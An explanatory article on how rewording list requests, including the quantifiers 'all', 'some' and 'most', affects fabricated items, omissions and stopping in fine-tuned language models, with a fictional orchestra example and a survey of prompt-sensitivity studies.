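# How question wording leads fine-tuned language models to fabricate list items, and how to test for it

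## Fine-tuning, list requests and false items

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with the wanted answers. Companies and researchers use it to give a general model the facts, format or tone of one field. A fine-tuned model may answer a question well when the user words it like the training examples, but worse when the user words it differently. Requests for lists are particularly risky because a list has no fixed length, so the model has to both produce the right items and stop at the right place. If it continues past the last correct item, the extra entries are wrong but look exactly like the correct ones.

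### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including a special token that marks the end of the answer. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks the end token. Some software always picks the most likely token. Other software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce four names on one run and six on the next.

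The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections in its network. Developers set the weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for non-specialists. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of content and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to its intended use. One post-training method, supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on a chosen dataset.

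For question-answer pairs, the arithmetic of fine-tuning is short. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, give the loss, the quantity that training drives down. For a question $x$ with a reference answer $y$ of $T$ tokens it is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each term in the formula is small when the model gives high probability to the next token of the reference answer, given the question and the preceding part of the answer. Training adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. The end marker normally counts as one of the answer's tokens, so training also teaches the model where answers end. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true, and it covers only the questions in the dataset. Training affects responses to other wordings only because the model uses the same weights for every wording.

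### General training and narrow fine-tuning

The chat models that most people use are also fine-tuned, but much more broadly. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published their training methods. Their instruction dataset contains about 2.15 million samples, according to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), and covers general chat, reasoning and the use of outside software, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The developers then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and after that used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on about 172,000 prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. The model's training therefore included requests in many forms, with answers of widely varying length.

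A narrow fine-tuning dataset can be tiny by comparison. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50. It also advises developers to use prompts like the ones they expect in their application, which is sensible but means the training data may not cover other phrasings. OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning service and no longer admits new users. Shi and colleagues used 9,600 pairs for each fine-tune, which is large for a narrow dataset but less than 0.5% of the Olmo 3 collection.

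In a dataset like that, the answers can share a regular form, and the model learns that form along with the facts. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models, once on technical documents about energy and engineering and once on recent biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the models' answers to general instructions had averaged about 340 before this fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the median reply to prompts from IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 190 words to 20. One model's score on that test fell from 71% to 9% after the biomedical training. When asked for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging the friend to vote, that model wrote 155 words before the training and a single eight-word sentence, beginning with a capital letter, afterwards.

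Scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that the researchers marked by the probability of each option. So the fine-tuning mostly left that knowledge in place and changed how the models answered, including how soon they stopped. This is good evidence that a narrow fine-tune can change when a model stops, but the answers became shorter, and Shi and colleagues did not study lists specifically. Their result alone would suggest that lists should end too early, so lists that run too long need some further explanation.

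### An orchestra with four violinists

Suppose that a fictional orchestra, the Lindmoor Chamber Orchestra, has four violinists: Marit Oldenkamp, Tomas Reyl, Ifeoma Durant and Piers Lansby. A developer fine-tunes a chat model on a few hundred question-answer pairs about the orchestra. Nearly all the questions about players are worded like "Who plays the harp?" or "Name a violinist" (the training wording), and nearly every answer is a single name. Each of the four violinists appears in several answers. Because the orchestra is fictional, the starting model had no information about it, so anything the fine-tuned model correctly reports about it comes from the fine-tuning.

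A user now types "List all the violinists", a wording that doesn't appear in the fine-tuning examples. The model replies "Marit Oldenkamp, Tomas Reyl, Ifeoma Durant, Piers Lansby, Greta Vandrey, Anselm Roke."

The true set, the complete collection of items that correctly answer the request, has four members, and the reply contains all of them. The two additions are both false. Greta Vandrey, the orchestra's cellist, is a misplaced item, which is something real that does not belong to the true set. Anselm Roke is a fabricated item, because nobody of that name occurs anywhere in the data. Alansari and Luqman (2025) make a similar distinction between factual contradiction and factual fabrication in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of false output from language models. Their examples are a model that gives Dammam, a real Saudi city, as the capital of Saudi Arabia (contradiction)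 and a named woman who travelled to Mars (fabrication). The difference matters in practice because a program that only checks whether each name occurs somewhere in the orchestra's records would reject Roke but accept Vandrey.

If the reply had ended with "Tomas Reyl" a second time, that entry would be a repeat. It would not be a false item, since Reyl does play the violin, but it would still make the list too long. If the reply had left out Lansby, that would be an omission. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that omissions are harder to notice than wrong entries, because a missing entry leaves nothing on the page for a reviewer to challenge. In the paper's experiments, which used models without a narrow fine-tune, omission was the dominant error.

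Padding means adding false items so that a list reaches an expected length. The term needs more care than the others because it describes a cause as well as an error. We can't tell from the single reply above whether the model included Vandrey because something in its training favours lists of about six, or because it mistook her for a violinist and would have listed her whatever the length.

### Same question or different question

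When a model answers a reworded question differently, a tester has to check whether the correct answer also changed before attributing the difference to the wording. A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the correct answer the same. Many rewordings are not paraphrases, often because they change the quantifier, the word or phrase that specifies how many are meant, such as "all", "some" or "at least five".

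| Request | Compared with "List all the violinists" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the violinists? | Paraphrase | The four names |
| List every violinist | Paraphrase | The four names |
| Name a violinist | Change of meaning | Any one of the four |
| Name some violinists | Change of meaning | Any two or more of the four |
| Name six violinists | Impossible request | The four names, and a statement that there are no others |

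The reply "Oldenkamp and Reyl" fully answers "Name some violinists" but omits two names if the request is "List every violinist". This difference comes from the questions, so a tester who counted it as inconsistency would penalize the model for reading them correctly. Including Anselm Roke, however, is an error under all five wordings.

If there are only four violinists, the request "Name six violinists" contains a false assumption. A model that adds two names has matched the requested number at the expense of the facts. It should instead give the four names and say that it has no more. "List all the violinists" contains no number, so if the model gives six names, the number must come from somewhere other than the request.

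### Naming and stopping

While writing a list, a model in effect faces the same two decisions over and over: what to name next, and whether to stop. ("Decision" here means no more than a choice of token from the computed probabilities.) Chen and colleagues put this into a formula. For a request $r$ and a list of items $e_1,\dots,e_k$,

$$P(e_1,\dots,e_k \mid r) = P(\text{stop} \mid r, e_1,\dots,e_k)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(e_i \mid r, e_1,\dots,e_{i-1}).$$

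The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of each item given the earlier ones, times the probability of stopping after the last item. The stopping term is easy to forget, but without it the formula can't distinguish a complete list from the start of a longer one. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, uses the same formula with tokens in place of items, because a "1" may be the whole answer or the start of "17". Similarly, the four violinists may be a complete list or the first four names in a list of six.

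Each item's probability also contains a stopping decision, because the model can name a third violinist only if it did not stop after the second. If $s_{i-1}$ is the chance of stopping after $i-1$ items, and $q_i$ the chance of the name $e_i$ given that the list goes on, then

$$P(e_i \mid r, e_1,\dots,e_{i-1}) = (1-s_{i-1})\,q_i.$$

Both $s$ and $q$ depend on the request $r$, so a new wording could disturb either.

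Research on models' inner workings gives some support for treating the two separately. On naming, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examined two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, as they listed three cities of a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. At each step the models first raised the scores of all the candidate answers and then, in their late layers, lowered the scores of those already given. If this suppression failed, the model would repeat an item. The finding may also explain false items. Once all four violinists are in the list, all four are suppressed, and the strongest remaining candidate may well be the cellist, or a name that merely resembles the others. This explanation of false items is an inference, since Yan and Jia's lists ended at three items and they analysed only runs with three correct answers. For songs and films, that meant setting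 aside more than 85% of the runs, partly because their matching of titles was strict.

The clearest evidence on how models stop a list comes from one that reads images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked it, for instance, to list the letter inside each heart. After the last letter, the model chooses between a comma, which continues the list, and the token that ends its turn. The researchers located the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that affect this choice and replaced their outputs with ones recorded in another run. This made the model continue a finished list in 100% of cases and stop an unfinished one in 96.8%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. However, Qwen3-VL-8B could see every correct item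 in the picture, whereas the orchestra model has only what its weights retain.

That leaves a model listing from memory without a clear signal that it has finished. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes the same problem in a task that ought to be easier, collecting every relevant item from a text. It attributes both missed items and repeats to the lack of any principled test of completeness when a model writes the list in one pass, even with unlimited room. If the list continues past the last true item, the model will probably guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

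A hypothetical example shows how much a change in the stopping probability can matter by itself. Suppose the correct list has four violinists, and at each of the first four steps the model has a 0.9 chance of adding one not yet listed. If it then stops with probability 0.95, it gives exactly the right list, in some order, with probability $0.9^4 \times 0.95$, or about 62%. If a new wording lowers only that stopping probability to 0.4, the chance of a correct list drops to 26%, although the model can recall the four names as well as before. If the stopping probability is also 0.4 after every further entry, a list that already includes all four violinists gains 1.5 extra entries on average, compared with about 0.05 when the probability is 0.95. These extra entries are all false items or repeats, because no true names are left.

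Suppose instead that the new wording leaves the probability of stopping unchanged at 0.95 but lowers the chance of a correct new name at each step from 0.9 to 0.75. The model then produces the right list about 30% of the time. This is close to the 26% from disturbed stopping, but here the cause is the lower chance of a correct name.

The orchestra model could plausibly go wrong both in when it stops and in whom it names. No fine-tuning example paired the word "all" with an answer about the orchestra, or showed a list of violinists ending after the fourth name. The model may stop as it did in the single-name answers of its fine-tuning, which would produce omissions, or as it did in the longer lists of its general training, which could produce extra names. It may also name the wrong people if fine-tuning tied the four names closely to "Name a violinist". Other wording would then make those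 names less likely, and the cellist's name could be a likely answer from the first item. Alansari and Luqman write that a model fine-tuned on narrow data can become overly sensitive to the patterns in it and, when a prompt departs from them, attempt answers beyond what it learned. They offer this as an explanation of false output in general and report no measurements on lists.

There is direct evidence that a phrase in the request can change how a model lists items while the set of correct items stays the same. When Gandikota and colleagues added an instruction to list the letters from right to left, the image model did so. When they blocked 16 attention heads from attending to the instruction, the model returned to left-to-right order in 98.4% of cases. Whether "all" has a similar effect on when a narrowly fine-tuned text model stops listing is a separate question, but the position of the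 errors offers a first clue. If only stopping is disturbed, the list begins with the four violinists and the false items come after them, as in the orchestra reply. If naming is disturbed, the cellist would appear among the first four entries, or a violinist would be missing.

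## How much rewording changes a fine-tuned model's answers

A paraphrase usually moves a model's average score by a few points, but it changes a much larger share of individual answers. In the most direct test so far, narrow fine-tuning made small models less sensitive to wording, while in larger models the effect depended on the model and the wording used in training. These experiments used classification, multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so any conclusion about lists is an inference.

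### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) ran an early test in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. They recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing, who wrote 319 instructions for 75 tasks: the 57 subjects of MMLU and 18 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a mixed set of reasoning and classification tests. They compared how five models, all broadly trained to follow instructions, performed with these instructions and with instructions from the models' own training data.

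With the new instructions, average accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. Scores also varied more across instructions. For the largest Flan-T5 model, which has 11 billion weights (11B), the standard deviation rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points. Accuracy on MMLU changed by less than one point for four of the five models, but Alpaca-7B's accuracy at sorting texts into several categories fell from 32.1% to 16.4%.

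On seven BIG-bench datasets, the 11B Flan-T5 scored higher on average with a familiar training instruction meant for a different task than with a correct instruction that was new to it. Sun and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of the new MMLU instructions were closer to those of the training instructions than the new BIG-bench ones were, which probably explains why MMLU scores fell less. If distance matters in the same way for lists, the orchestra model should do better with "Who are the violinists?", which resembles its training question "Who plays the harp?", than with "List all the violinists".

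This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of familiarity, because the training instructions were general, while the students wrote most of theirs for one task. It also doesn't show whether fine-tuning raised or lowered sensitivity to wording, which would require testing the same model before and after fine-tuning.

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen3 chat model (1.7B, 4B and 8B) on a narrow task, judging whether a passage answers a search query. The only possible answers were "Relevant" and "Irrelevant". The training data consisted of 10,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a standard collection for search research, and every example carried the same instruction.

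The test used ten paraphrases of the instruction, none identical to the training wording. For each query, the model ranked 100 candidate passages by how much more probable it made "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score for each paraphrase was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten.

Choi defines three quantities. If $M(\theta, I_k)$ is the score of model $\theta$ under paraphrase $I_k$, then wording sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores:

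$$S(\theta)=\operatorname{Std}_{k}\,M(\theta,I_k).$$

The effect of fine-tuning with a training instruction $T$ is the change in that number:

$$\Delta S_T = S^{T}_{\text{post}} - S_{\text{pre}}.$$

A negative value means that the paraphrases matter less after fine-tuning. Finally, the contrast between two training instructions is

$$D(T_A,T_B)=\Delta S_{T_B}-\Delta S_{T_A}=S^{T_B}_{\text{post}}-S^{T_A}_{\text{post}}.$$

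$T_A$ is a short instruction to decide whether the passage answers the query. $T_B$ adds a long definition of relevance, which excludes passages that only touch on the topic. Choi ran each fine-tune three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Mean score | Sensitivity $S$ | Gap between best and worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.37 | 0.0905 | 0.275 |
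| Qwen3-1.7B | Short instruction | 0.52 | 0.0265 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Detailed instruction | 0.50 | 0.0299 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.64 | 0.0332 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short instruction | 0.72 | 0.0143 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | Detailed instruction | 0.71 | 0.0152 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.71 | 0.0126 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B | Short instruction | 0.74 | 0.0086 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-8B | Detailed instruction | 0.73 | 0.0189 | 0.056 |

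In the two smaller models, sensitivity to wording fell by 54% to 71%. To check how much this result depended on the particular queries, Choi recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of the queries, and the 95% intervals for all four reductions excluded zero. Fine-tuning therefore made the small models less dependent on wording, even though it used a single fixed wording. After fine-tuning, the best and worst paraphrases still differed by 4 to 9 points on a 100-point scale.

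The 8B model started with lower sensitivity. Its $S$ fell by 31% after training with the short instruction and rose by 50% after training with the detailed one, but neither change was reliable alone, since both intervals included zero. The difference between them, $D$, was reliable at 0.0103, with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. This is possible because both changes are measured from the same $S_{\text{pre}}$, so the uncertainty in that number cancels out. All three random seeds gave a positive $D$. A third training instruction, intermediate in detail, gave nearly the same contrast with the short one (0.0106).

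A $D$ of 0.0103 is only about one point on a 100-point scale. The individual scores make its practical meaning clearer. After training with the detailed instruction, the 8B model improved on eight of the ten paraphrases and got slightly worse on two. On one of those two, the terse "Does the passage answer the query?", the score fell from 0.702 to 0.690. That drop is smaller than the variation between seeds, so it may be chance, but it illustrates how the average can rise even if fine-tuning doesn't help with every wording.

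Choi repeated the comparison on two models of similar size from other developers and did not clearly find the same contrast. For Gemma-2-9B, $D$ was 0.0024, in the same direction, but the interval included zero (−0.0013 to 0.0086). For Mistral-7B, $D$ was −0.0009 (−0.0044 to 0.0027). A tester therefore can't predict from a model's size alone whether the training wording will matter.

### Why relevance judgements say little about lists

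A relevance judgement doesn't test whether a model names list items correctly or knows when to end the list, because the model only chooses between two given labels. In the MS MARCO tests, the model didn't write anything, because Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. Such scoring can miss large changes in written output. Fine-tuning by Shi and colleagues left MMLU scores almost unchanged but lowered scores on four benchmarks that required written answers by 35 points on average.

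The relevance task in Choi's experiment also gives the model the passage, so a paraphrase that disrupts recall would do little harm there, but it would do a lot of harm when the model writes a list from memory.

The most important difference between a relevance test and a list request may be the role of the instruction. Choi does not identify why sensitivity fell, but after thousands of identical instructions, the model may respond mainly to the query and passage and less to the instruction. That would be harmless in a relevance test, where all ten paraphrases ask for the same thing. It could be a serious fault in a list request, because "Name a violinist" and "List all the violinists" need different answers. A model that has learned to ignore the difference would look stable across paraphrases while getting the quantifier wrong, so a low $S$ on paraphrases is no evidence that the model handles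 "all" correctly.

When fine-tuning teaches new facts, it is almost bound to raise $S$, however well it works. On questions about the Lindmoor orchestra, for example, the starting model would score about zero under every wording, so its $S$ would also be about zero. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found a related pattern among 34 models that answered paraphrased multiple-choice questions. Among models of up to 15B parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent, often because they repeated the same wrong option. For new facts, $D$ is more useful than $S$ because it compares two fine-tunes, and the starting model drops out of the calculation.

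### Is the sensitivity real?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. A reworded prompt may lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently, and a program that looks for one exact form will then mark it wrong. Scoring by the probabilities of the answer options can also misjudge a model that would have expressed its answer in another form.

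Hua and colleagues tested seven general chat models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a second language model as judge. Given the question and the correct answer, the judge decided whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. On mathematics problems, where the scoring rules already treated equivalent expressions as equal, accuracy varied little with the template under either method.

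This is strong evidence that bad scoring can create apparent sensitivity, and it applies directly to lists. A program that accepts only "Marit Oldenkamp" would count "M. Oldenkamp" as an omission and a false item, even though the answer is correct. But the experiment doesn't show that wording is harmless, because the 12 templates changed the instructions and answer format around each question but not the question itself, and none of the models had a narrow fine-tune.

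The human check in the same study also suggests that wording may matter more than the study concluded. Annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong, and for the other 27%, correctness varied between templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, correctness varied for 48%.

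### Stable averages and unstable answers

Rewording a question can change a model's individual answers without changing its average accuracy, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose the orchestra model answers correctly about the violinists when the request begins "Who are" but not when it begins "List every", and the reverse is true for the cellists. The model scores 50% with each wording, so $S$ is zero, even though the wording determines whether each answer is right.

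Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, measured how common this is. For each question, Sadrieh took the gap between the best and the worst wording and averaged these gaps over all questions (the local span). The global span is the gap between the best and worst wordings after averaging each wording's score over the questions. The share of the variation that the averages hide is

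$$1-\frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}.$$

It would be 100% in the orchestra example. It averaged 54% for fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 11 datasets not used in training, so a tester who compares only the average score of each wording will miss about half of the variation. Lunardi and colleagues found similar instability in general models, where 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer across the original wording and five paraphrases. They took the most probable answer option as the model's choice, so Hua's objection may apply to some of those cases.

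The random choice of tokens can also change an answer, even when the wording stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, separated the two effects by giving four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampling five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

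Several judges scored these open-ended answers instead of a matching program, which makes a scoring artefact less likely. The difference of about ten points is a reasonable estimate of the effect of wording alone for that model and benchmark. Some of the changes a tester sees, 6.6% in this case, would occur without any rewording.

### When two ways of scoring disagree

Choi's evidence on scoring is the most relevant because it comes from a narrow fine-tune. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B judged whether products matched shopping queries from ESCI, an Amazon dataset. Choi scored the same models in two ways. In free generation, the model wrote its answer and a program read the label from it. In forced choice, the program took whichever label the model gave the higher probability.

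Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from about 66% to 67% under both scoring methods, but the results for sensitivity differed. Under free generation, $S$ rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 with one training instruction and to 0.0171 with another. Under forced choice, it started at 0.0136 and ended at 0.0119 and 0.0138. Invalid answers can't explain the difference, since the model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time. The changes amount to half a point of accuracy or less, and Choi calculated intervals only for the MS MARCO results, so neither set of results establishes a real increase or decrease. The safer conclusion is that testers need to use one scoring method throughout, and that for lists it has to be free generation, because under forced choice the model never decides when to stop.

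Unlike the MS MARCO test, this one included the training instructions among its ten test wordings. Under both scoring methods, each fine-tuned model did best on the instruction it was trained with, scoring 2.4 to 3.4 points above its average on the other nine. One of these instructions had scored below average before the fine-tuning. This is the same advantage for familiar wording that Sun and colleagues found, here in a newer model with a narrow fine-tune. A developer who tests only with the training wording should expect to overestimate performance by a few points on a simple labelling task. The overestimate could be larger on lists, since there are more ways to fail, but Choi's data aren't enough to tell.

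### Larger and newer models

Larger models are generally steadier, as Choi's starting models were. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models of the same series. Nearly all chat versions were also less sensitive than the base models they were made from. The researchers used an internal measure of sensitivity: how much each combination of words in the question contributes to the probability of the right answer, and how far those contributions shift when the prompt changes. Most of the prompt changes were trivial, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", but the pattern also held for paraphrases on open-ended tasks.

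That result supports the view that broad fine-tuning lowers sensitivity. It doesn't show what happens when a developer further trains a chat model, which is already fairly steady, on one wording. It is also consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that the gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink in Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion weights, because a larger model can vary less across new wordings and still do better on familiar ones.

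Some strong commercial models are sensitive to rewording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. With the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points on average and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. None of six open models lost more than 1.2. Typing errors and odd spacing had a larger effect, lowering each of the eight models' scores by between 6 and 10 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues note may have standardized the language and made the questions easier. Questions from real users could therefore cause larger losses than machine-written paraphrases.

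Other results for recent models are more reassuring. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models kept 97% to 99% accuracy on the American law school admission test whether they received no extra prompt, an expert persona or a strict answer format. This is limited evidence about rewording, because the exam questions did not change and scores that close to the maximum leave little room for variation. Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 Mini with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on a test of calling software tools, where their average scores were nearly equal. GPT-5.4 Mini was 9.6 percentage points more likely to succeed on all five wordings, but 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one. Despite the similar averages, GPT-5.4 Mini is the better choice for someone who relies on a single answer to a single wording, because it is steadier.

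Extra reasoning does not reliably make models less sensitive to wording. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3 points, but the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points. None of the commercial models in these comparisons had been narrowly fine-tuned, so further training might improve or damage their steadiness, and it did both to Choi's 8B model.

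## Choosing the wordings: "all", "some", "most" and requests that assume an answer exists

In tests on general models, lists requested with "every" leave out many correct items as well as including fabricated ones, and the balance between these errors depends on the model and the task. The tests therefore don't support the assumption that "all" in a list request mainly causes fabrication. There is better evidence that models fabricate when a request assumes that something exists. None of these experiments compared "all" with "some" in a narrowly fine-tuned model, so a tester needs to try both.

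### What each quantifier asks for

A quantifier in a sentence describes how two sets overlap. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the standard definitions for two sets $P$ and $Q$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{All Ps are Qs:}\quad & P\subseteq Q\\
\text{Some Ps are Qs:}\quad & P\cap Q\neq\emptyset\\
\text{Most Ps are Qs:}\quad & |P\cap Q|>|P-Q|\\
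\text{Many Ps are Qs:}\quad & |P\cap Q|>n_c,\ \text{for some large } n_c\\
\text{Few Ps are Qs:}\quad & |P\cap Q|<n_c,\ \text{for some small } n_c
\end{aligned}$$

Here $|P\cap Q|$ is the number of members that $P$ and $Q$ share, and $|P-Q|$ is the number of members of $P$ that are not in $Q$. The threshold $n_c$ depends on context, which is why "many" and "few" are vague.

Let $V$ be the true set of four violinists and $L$ the set of names on the list. A correct list must contain only violinists, so $L\subseteq V$ whatever the quantifier. It must also include as much of $V$ as the quantifier requires. For "all", that means $V\subseteq L$, so the two conditions together require $L=V$. The six-name orchestra reply satisfies $V\subseteq L$ but not $L\subseteq V$.

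"Name most of the violinists" requires at least three names, because two of the four is not a majority. The definition of "some" requires only one shared member, but the plural in "Name some violinists" means the answer needs at least two names. People often understand "some" as "some but not all", because a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so. Linguists call this inference about the speaker a scalar implicature. It is not part of the definition, so a tester should accept all four names for either request.

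"Many" and "a few" don't set a clear number. Four violinists might be many for a small ensemble and few for a symphony orchestra, so a tester can count false items but has no sound basis for counting omissions. Comparing the number of false items across wordings also requires some care, because a longer list has more opportunities for error. "Name a violinist" will usually produce fewer false items than "List all the violinists" even if the word "all" has no effect of its own.

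### How models interpret quantifiers

Early results were poor. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, measured the probability that models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters gave to the last word of sentences such as "Most postmen carry mail" and "Few postmen carry mail". A model that takes the quantifier into account should give "mail" a lower probability in the "few" sentence. The largest GPT-3 model got this right in about 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

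Earlier researchers had used the same sentences as Gupta to compare "mail" with an odd ending, "oil", after the same quantifier. They concluded that larger models were worse at understanding "few". Gupta repeated the comparison without any quantifier and got almost the same scores, so the earlier test had mostly measured how typical each phrase was. A list test that uses only one quantifier has the same weakness, because a model that ignores the quantifier can still pass it.

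Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that language models cannot learn the full meaning of "every". Their proof uses the sentence "Every object is blue" and strings of statements about object 1, object 2 and so on. A model that had learned "every" could judge whether a string of any length fits the sentence. But a language model multiplies the probabilities of a string's parts, so the result shrinks as the string grows and eventually falls below any fixed threshold for acceptance.

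The theorem implies that each model has some length beyond which it fails, but it doesn't give that length. For a small set, a statement about "every" member is equivalent to a short series of statements joined by "and". The theorem is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can list four violinists.

In a more recent test, Montero and colleagues showed images of black squares and white circles to five models and to 240 people who between them spoke six languages. Each chose "most", "many", "some" or "a few" to describe how many of the objects were squares, and estimated the proportion. People's use of "most" peaked when they judged that 91% to 100% of the objects were squares. The models' use peaked for proportions between 51% and 70%, which fits the definition but not the usual human usage. GPT-4o also used "most" for proportions below half, which contradicts the definition.

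"Many" was the hardest word for the models across the languages. The middle half of people's uses covered proportions from 40% to 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for the two reasoning models. These results are a good reason to leave "many" out of a list test, or to score it only for false items. They don't directly apply to "all", which was not among the choices.

Montero and colleagues asked models to choose a quantifier that described a picture. Obeying a quantifier in a request is a different ability, because the model also has to produce the items and stop. An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how far apart understanding and listing can be. They gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "ends with the letter 's'", and asked for every word that fitted the rule. They scored each list by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall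 (the share of the true set that the list includes):

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|L\cap V|}{|L|+|V|}.$$

The six-name orchestra reply would have an F1 score of $2\times4/(6+4)=0.8$. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.259 on the word lists. Chen and colleagues then asked the same model to write a short Python function that would accept the right words and reject the others. When they ran its functions on the same word lists, the average F1 was 0.999. So the model could express the rule almost perfectly but could not reliably list the words that satisfy it.

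### Does "all" lead to false items or omissions?

Chen and colleagues' main experiment compared listing with judging, where the model answered yes or no for each of the 15 words separately. The F1 scores below come from 240 word lists, or 120 where the models used reasoning.

| Model | Judging each word | Listing every word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.252 |
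| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.259 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 |

In the Qwen2.5 family, listing improved with model size but remained less accurate than judging. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the model was given all the candidate words in both conditions. The gap also appeared with numbers. For rules such as "is even" or "is prime", the Qwen2.5 models had F1 scores of 0.94 to 1.00 when judging but only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing.

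Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap for the two commercial models, probably because it let them check each word against the rule before answering. Reasoning may help less when a model lists violinists from memory, since it has no given set of candidates to check.

The wording of the listing request also affected list quality. Chen and colleagues tried the original prompt and three rewritten versions on Qwen2.5-14B, and F1 ranged from 0.460 to 0.572, although this model did not have a narrow fine-tune.

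A low F1 can come from false items, omissions or both. Chen and colleagues describe omission as the dominant error, but their evidence is mixed. The most striking figure comes from a company's system for writing school tests, in which language models listed the acceptable answers to fill-in questions. An automatic grader attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones, but when rerun on the same questions, it repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts, so the ratio of about ten to one is unreliable.

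A model had also reviewed the answer lists, which probably skewed the ratio. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of synonyms and asked models to correct them. Qwen2.5-7B removed 71% of the planted wrong entries but restored only 10% of the missing correct ones. A review like this leaves mostly omissions, whatever errors the original list contained.

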